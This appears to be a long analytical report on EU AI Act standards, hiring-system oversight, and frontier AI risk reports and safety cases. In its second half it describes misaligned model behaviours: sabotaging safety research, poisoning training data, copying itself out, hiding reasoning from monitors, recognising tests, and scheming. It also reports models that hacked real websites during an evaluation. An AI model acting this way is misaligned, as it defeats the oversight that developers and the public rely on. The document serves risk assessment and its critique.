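An outside assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated to check products. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve one, according to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amendment, they can still do so only if they have also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's design requirements.

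A hiring system can therefore go on sale without any outsider having examined it. National market surveillance authorities can later investigate, demand documents and order a system off the market. A provider can also avoid the duties for a system on the Annex III list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. Dutch auditors had already found that government organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

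### Standards that missed their deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 and moved the duties for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the law are the shortage of standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct control, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

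By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, aimed mainly at Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The standard covers how a company organises its work, and following it does not create a presumption that a provider's logs, instructions, supervision or security are adequate.

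The remaining timetable is tight. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and the Official Journal listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The logging standard is due for publication on 30 May 2027. If its listing took as long as that of EN 18286, providers would have about three months to use it before the duties for listed uses began.

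Systems already on the market get more time to comply. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring system before the duties apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Recital 39 of the amending law explains this rule but does not mention retraining, so a provider that retrains its model every month will need to know whether that counts as a significant design change.

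### What the logging draft requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, with traceability suited to its purpose. The records should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use, according to the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

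The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. According to *Article 12 record keeping*, that log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from BAUER GROUP, mistakenly presents almost the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

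The draft standard prEN 18229-1, published for comment in May 2026 as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, should fill this gap. It generally defines traceability as the ability to trace a system and its history from specification to retirement, but it uses a narrower definition for Article 12. Under that definition, the logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs could meet this definition without showing whether a particular rejection was fair.

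The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, such as a change in sensor readings, accuracy, security status or data quality. An expected change that does not happen also counts, such as when a recruiter never opens a rejected application they were supposed to read. Software that records only clicks would miss this event.

Providers must set the level of traceability based on the hazardous situations they have identified. If any of these could cause irreversible harm, providers must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This method resembles assigning an integrity level, and could require much longer retention than the Act's general minimum of six months.

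### From a hiring hazard to log fields

Suppose a company receives 120 job applications a month, half of them from women. A model ranks the applications, and a recruiter reads only the top tenth. The model has learned to penalise gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have taken parental leave.

The draft defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Here, the hazard is the penalty for gaps. The hazardous situation arises when someone with a gap applies and the recruiter relies on the ranking. The harm is that the applicant loses a fair chance at the job because of their sex. The draft counts interference with a fundamental right as harm even if the person never finds out. This harm is arguably also irreversible, because by the time anyone discovers the problem, the company will have hired someone else.

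The log for this system might contain the following fields.

| Event | Fields | Question for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks an application | Time, application number, model version, employment dates it extracted, score, rank | Did the approved version read the application correctly? |
| The recruiter makes a decision | Applications opened, cut-off, decision, reason for any override | Did a person consider this applicant? |
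| A required review does not happen | Application number, reviewer's role, deadline | Was the promised supervision real? |
| Someone uses the system for a new kind of job | Job type, language, user | Was the use within the intended purpose? |
| The supplier or employer changes the system | Old and new versions, date, approver | Is this still the system that the provider assessed? |
| The monthly check runs | Selection rates for men and women, numbers of applications | Is there a pattern to investigate? |

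If the model puts 12% of men and 8% of women in the top tenth, the company needs data on about 690 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 60 men and 60 women apply each month, collecting that data takes nearly a year. A company that deleted its logs after six months would never have logs for more than 360 applicants of each sex. If it kept monthly totals, it could still detect the difference, but it could no longer identify the women affected.

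Suppose a woman complains after 14 months. The log shows that she ranked 31st out of 120 and that nobody opened her application. An investigator who also has the saved model can rank that month's applications again without the penalty for gaps and see whether she would have reached the top twelve. Without the model, the investigator could confirm which version the company used but not how the penalty affected her rank.

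Keeping such records for longer adds to the conflict between privacy and testing for bias. Since 2026 the Act has allowed deployers as well as providers to process specially protected data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. However, they must delete this data once they have corrected the bias, which could be before an affected applicant brings a claim.

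### The other drafts

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) adapts established product-safety methods and covers the process from identifying hazards to monitoring whether the provider's controls work. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two suppliers of hiring software could therefore follow the same process and accept different rates of wrongful rejection. SMIRK's safety case had a similar weakness, since it gave little evidence that its limit on false positives was strict enough.

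That draft cites prEN 18229-1 under an older title that also included transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 version covers only logging, so those subjects need separate documents. All of these standards were still under development in October 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires them to cover every element of Articles 13 and 14. It also refers readers to its section 2.5 for sector-specific human oversight requirements, but that section contains none. Recruiters and radiologists supervise software in very different ways, so one general standard could easily be too vague for both.

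The request requires the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, to cover all the attacks in Article 15 and to consider the Cyber Resilience Act and ETSI's work. The request also defines accuracy as the ability to perform the task for which the system was designed, with a statistical score as only one way to measure it. A hiring model that correctly predicts past managers' choices 95% of the time may still be bad at finding people who can do the job.

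### Whether reviewers can do what Article 14 expects

The oversight duty assumes that a person can tell when the software is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this in hiring. In the experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. They selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

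Expertise only partly protects against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Reviewers who don't defer can also do damage, by overruling correct outputs. Let *a* be the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The accuracy of the final decisions is

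*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

so review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *as*. If the software is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct output. Someone who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs lowers the accuracy from 90% to 89.5%.

This may help explain why, across the 106 experiments reviewed in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Working together tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. Overrides can also be biased. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The score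 led them to raise their risk estimates more for black defendants than for white ones.

Ben Green (2022) concluded from such evidence in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies require, and that the policies make it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. Article 14 comes close to this by requiring that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it does not specify how to measure effectiveness.

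Some evidence on human oversight is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave some staff on a child-protection hotline the wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had information about the family besides the score, but a recruiter looking at a ranked list may not have comparable information about the candidates.

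Interface design can also reduce overreliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked them less. An employer under pressure to fill jobs quickly might well switch such a feature off.

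The Act puts some of the responsibility on the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to assign supervision of a system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter with the authority to override a system's ranking of applicants has no time to do so when processing 500 applications in an afternoon. Tesla's updated warnings to drivers also raised the question of whether a supervisory measure changes what people do.

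A standard could settle part of this with a test. The provider would insert known errors among ordinary outputs, ask typical users to review all the outputs under realistic time pressure, and report *c* and *s*. For hiring, the reviewers could also read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores. That would take staff time but would show how many good candidates the system ranks too low.

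For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Both people compare the same two faces, which the software matched because they are similar, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. If each wrongly accepted 20% of false matches, the share that got past both would probably be higher than the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

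### Applying product safety to fundamental rights

The Act uses product safety methods to protect rights such as non-discrimination. Almada and Petit (2023), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the two fit together poorly. Product safety compares amounts of harm and accepts some residual risk. Suppose an update to a hiring model cuts wrongful rejections from 100 to 60, but wrongful rejections of disabled applicants rise from 5 to 15. The update reduces total harm, but that does not answer a discrimination claim from the ten additional disabled applicants.

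Rights law does involve weighing, which weakens the objection somewhat. A court can accept a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. But the court hears from the people affected, whereas under the Act the provider usually sets the criteria for acceptable risk long before it knows who will be affected. Rights also depend on context and national law. prEN 18228 has an annex on this variation and on setting criteria for interference with rights, but a provider cannot use any such annex to determine in advance whether a particular employer's reason for a practice is good enough.

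Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would take place in private standards bodies. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, a civil society group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but asked it for more transparency, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission's request for the standards does require the two bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights, and Commission officials attend their meetings as observers.

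The best argument for product-safety methods is that they don't depend on victims coming forward. A woman whose job application nobody opened has little reason to suspect the ranking, so she could hardly sue over it. A provider that has to look for hazards in advance might find the ranking's penalty for employment gaps before it affects anyone. The Act also requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score credit, to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but most private employers do not have to.

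A presumption of conformity also covers only the Act's own requirements, so an employer could use a system that conforms to every harmonised standard and still lose a discrimination case. Under European equality law, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once a job applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The system's log may contain those facts, but the Act entitles the applicant only to an explanation of the system's role. An equality body that wants the documentation now has to request it through the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets it ask the company directly.

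## Risk reports for frontier language models

A provider of hiring software can start its risk assessment under the EU AI Act from the software's intended purpose. A frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, has no single purpose, and customers use it to write code, summarise medical records and operate other software. The model's developer therefore has to make the much broader argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any setting where people use it.

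Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this argument in periodic risk reports. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low".

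### Borrowing the safety case

The reports grew out of a proposal to borrow safety cases from older industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) both pointed out that operators in fields such as nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built templates for them.

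Clymer and colleagues start from an outcome that the developer must prevent, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer then argues that the model will not cause it during a set period of deployment. They describe four arguments the developer can make: the model is incapable of causing the catastrophe, safeguards are strong enough to stop it, the model is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge the model safe.

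The developer of a weak model needs only the first, which is called an inability argument. Suppose a company wants to show that its model cannot break into a power station's computers. It has to establish four things:

- The attack requires certain skills, such as finding unknown flaws in software.
- The company's tests measure those skills and are no harder than a real attack.
- The testers saw the model's full ability, because they gave it good tools and instructions and it did not hold back.
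- The model failed the tests.

If all four are true, the model could not carry out the attack even if it tried, so its aims hardly matter. Inability arguments also don't require the company to understand how the model works inside, which makes them attractive for learned models, since nobody can trace these from requirement to code.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The section on misalignment is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. It considers eight ways a model could use its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model could deliberately do poor safety research, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself to outside computers or undermine decisions in a major government.

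Anthropic treats misalignment as known if it has reason to think that it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of these kinds,

risk = *p* × *h* × *u*,

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the catastrophic harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The table shows which claims support each factor.

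| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | The expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |

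Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the first six claims alone would imply a "very low" risk from the kinds of misalignment in the table. Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain than before.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence. It has not seen severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier Claude models. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to notice. It thinks its actual training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment without researchers noticing. It also found none when it tested the finished models.

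Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they would be misleading for different reasons, but in Anthropic's case the reasons overlap. If its models could hide misalignment from testers, the evidence from both earlier models and current tests would mislead the company.

Claim 5 relies partly on the argument that a model would usually have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of 50 attempts would be 99.5%. But if every attempt used the same gap in the monitoring, the extra attempts would hardly raise the chance of detection. The argument also does not cover a single attempt that causes irreversible harm, which Anthropic addresses separately.

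### The claim that the others need

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In Anthropic's tests, the models were bad at doing complicated reasoning without writing it down, keeping their plans out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

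A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability of dangerous misalignment before testing and *d* the chance that the tests would reveal it. If the tests find nothing, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the tests would reveal misalignment 95% of the time (*d* = 95%), a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.6%. If *d* is only 30%, a clean result lowers it to just 7.2%. Claim 1 is in effect a claim that *d* is high. Models that recognise tests can lower *d*, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

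A model that could hide misalignment from tests might also hide it from the monitoring that Claim 5 relies on, so one mistaken assumption can increase several factors at once. If the probability of misalignment were 7.2% instead of 0.6%, and safeguards prevented only 10% of the harm instead of 50%, the risk would be more than 20 times as high.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true of current models but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, begun after similar events at OpenAI. According to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also overlooked a gap in one of its chemical and biological misuse classifiers for eleven months.

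The two lapses show that Anthropic can miss things that nobody was hiding, which weakens the argument that "we would have noticed", though neither lapse shows that the models were covertly misaligned. Mowshowitz also worries that developers who know which tests they will use may gradually train models to do well on them. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, and its review raised the same concern.

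### What METR saw and concluded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to accept its descriptions of the tests and monitoring. Auditors of a welfare score would consider this very limited access. METR had received more for an earlier review in March, when Anthropic provided other material along with an unredacted report on sabotage risks (METR, 2026).

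Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in these ways. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

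A reader can accept the rating and reject much of the argument for it without contradiction. A fire inspector could similarly judge that a concrete warehouse is unlikely to burn down without knowing whether its smoke alarms work. But Anthropic keeps building more capable models, which could increase the risk, just as filling the warehouse with timber would.

The review also shows that omissions from a public risk report can give readers too favourable a view of a developer's monitoring. The internal report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of weak monitoring could help someone exploit it.

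METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also says evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR's next review covered the section on models that automate research and drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

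Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research "very low", but in May METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR remained critical after getting better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

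### When a model outgrows its tests

An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it can't do a dangerous task, loses its support once the model passes the test for that task. The developer then needs either a harder test or a different argument. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the test may be easier than the real task.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model METR had tested could do. METR (2026) therefore could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks.

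METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and its results suggested that the model was roughly as capable as the trend in earlier models would predict. Anthropic also supplied a little evidence. METR's judgement may well be sound, but readers have to trust the evaluators more than they would if the model had simply failed a test.

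Even if the model had failed all 38 tasks, and the tasks were a random sample, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7.6%, by the same reasoning as for a car with a clean record. At that rate, a model that can try thousands of times could still succeed.

Anthropic has relied on its models' limited capabilities since at least its February *Risk Report* (2026), in which one of the main claims about sabotage depended on them. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on Clymer and colleagues' other arguments, chiefly that safeguards will work or that the model is trustworthy. METR found these parts of Anthropic's case less convincing. Limited capabilities are therefore the strongest support for the "low" rating, but also the support likely to disappear first.

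Developers set capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and plan stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Feakins and colleagues compare these thresholds to integrity levels. An international standard defines the integrity levels used in the car industry, whereas each AI company writes its own thresholds and can revise them. In its August report, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

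Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Revising a badly chosen threshold can be sensible, because nobody knew in advance what would matter. But a company that revises a threshold after seeing the results loses the main advantage of having set it beforehand.

### The engineers' critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, whose researchers also developed the method behind SMIRK's safety case. They support using safety cases for frontier models but think AI researchers have adopted the name and left out much of the engineering. They argue that the success of safety cases in other fields is a reason to use them for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the methods behind that success.

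They first object that the cases start too late. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy, so the developer builds a model, tests it, and then argues that the tests found nothing unacceptable. Aircraft engineers get most of their confidence from decisions they made throughout the design, though they also test engines by firing birds into them. A frontier developer could also record its design decisions, such as why it removed certain training data or rejected a design that would have made the model's written reasoning harder to follow.

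This objection applies less to Anthropic's August report than to the 2024 proposals. The report examines how Anthropic trained its models, how staff use them before release and how the company reviews them before internal use. But it still assesses models that already exist, while a safety engineer would have started the case before training.

The second objection is that the proposals skip much of the hazard analysis by starting from catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues use the example of goal misspecification, in which developers give a model a goal that does not capture what they want. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. Safety engineers would ordinarily record it in the hazard log, a running list of hazards and the measures against them, long before anyone could estimate the damage. Starting from catastrophes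 keeps the analysis manageable but can leave out smaller harms, such as flattery that worsens a user's mental illness.

Some cases also connect claims directly to evidence, with no argument in between. A template from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed 40 hacking exercises. The developer has to explain why the exercises represent real attacks, why the testers had seen the model's full ability, and why an attacker with better tools would not succeed. A reviewer can challenge these reasons only if the developer has written them down.

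The critics' objection to "risk cases" is less persuasive. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators review risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases after the Nimrod inquiry, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. This historical correction is fair, but a reviewer could still benefit from reading the best argument that a model is unsafe.

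### Working through their example

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. They divide this goal between two hazardous events, then divide each event by stage of the model's life. One event is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. A developer might fill in the outline like this:

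| Stage | CBRN weapons | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Remove dangerous material from the training data, and train the model to refuse harmful requests | Train the model to reason about safety rules, and keep its written reasoning readable |
| Deployment | Restrict who can use the model, and block dangerous answers | Test for deception, and limit the model's access to important systems |
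| After deployment | Look for misuse and new ways around the safeguards | Look for deceptive behaviour, and revise the case if any appears |

For weapons, the engineers first try to eliminate the hazard, but the model learns about dangerous chemistry and biology from its training data, and there is too much data to remove everything relevant. They therefore try to reduce the risk with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly and can train the model to refuse harmful requests.

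That method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and the first method can also make the model more likely to flatter users. A named person, the risk owner, must accept the remaining risks in writing or spend more on reducing them.

For deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Their own critique applies to this figure, which also needs an argument, because training may have made the model more honest or may have taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that these are hard to tell apart in companies' alignment results.

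Unlike Anthropic's formula, the outline makes gaps visible and records who accepted which risk. But preventing two hazardous events would not rule out every catastrophe. The top goal also needs an argument that its list of hazardous events is complete, just as Anthropic needs Claim 7. Mowshowitz rejects that claim because Anthropic chose the eight pathways itself and prepared for them, so its success against them may not carry over to a danger nobody listed.

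Deciding how much risk to accept is also hard. If the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But nobody can estimate the benefit of another month of alignment training the way a nuclear operator can often estimate how much a second valve would reduce the chance of a leak. Two careful developers could therefore apply the same rule and stop at very different points.

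### The developers' side

Anthropic avoids the term "safety case" partly because it accepts some of this criticism. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman, who led the pilot report, said that in other fields the term implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics. AI safety has neither, so the team chose the weaker term "risk report".

Frontier models also have no agreed list of hazards, as Feakins and colleagues concede. They add that no regulations or industry standards yet exist from which a developer could derive detailed safety requirements. An AI company therefore has to decide for itself which hazards count, how to measure them and what result is good enough, whereas a carmaker can look up how strict its process must be for a brake.

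In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify further differences between AI development and older industries. Engineers normally specify what a system should do and then build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. They also often lack reliable correct answers to check the model against. If a model and a panel of officials disagree about the best bid for a government contract, the officials may be wrong. A supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that build on it.

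Lee and colleagues respond by adapting the format, with templates for claims that a system is no worse than an existing one and for revising a case after an update. This seems better than abandoning structured arguments. Without failure statistics, a developer cannot put a reliable number on the risk, but can still keep a hazard log or explain why a test supports a claim.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that has to produce a safety case before a release already knows the conclusion it must reach. Leveson makes much the same criticism of safety cases in older industries.

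Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies to the version AI researchers have adopted. This is only a partial answer, because engineers outside AI have made the same mistake, as with the Nimrod aircraft.

The people who write a risk report can at least conclude that the risk is high. But they work for a company that wants to keep using its models, and Anthropic has never rated the risk from misalignment above "low". However, it raised the rating in August and disclosed mistakes that outsiders might never have discovered. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of these reports but now thinks they are worth having for that reason.

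Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is valuable for outside groups to evaluate safety cases but more urgent to produce more evidence about the risk. Companies' current claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would like outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and other scientists could check the investigators' reasoning.

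Cotra's proposal would reduce the problem of withheld examples but not eliminate it. Anthropic says some information is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious actors. She acknowledges that METR, in its own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents, described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

### Beyond the model

Kroll and colleagues' system-safety critique of accuracy scores also applies to frontier models. Hacking and alignment tests evaluate the model, which is only one component of a system, but the danger depends on which tools the model has, who supervises it and what the organisation does after a warning. A model that is harmless as a chatbot could be dangerous with permission to change a company's servers.

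Anthropic's report covers more than test scores. It also describes code review, monitoring and restrictions on what models can reach inside the company. Anthropic has less control over what happens outside it. It argues that harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated. This argument is of little use for judging the risk at any particular customer, whose staff and permissions may be quite different from Anthropic's.

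Its definition of misalignment also leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz considers this a serious omission, since much of the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to the models' goals. The chemical reactor in Leveson's example overheated even though every component worked, and an AI agent could similarly cause an accident without a misaligned goal.

Feakins and colleagues criticise earlier work for implying that arguments about a developer's culture are relevant only to weak models. They suggest that such arguments may matter more for opaque, highly capable models, because these leave people more dependent on the organisation around them. A hospital that gives such a model access to patients' records would still need its own hazard analysis, since Anthropic's report covers catastrophes, not errors such as sending a test result to the wrong patient.
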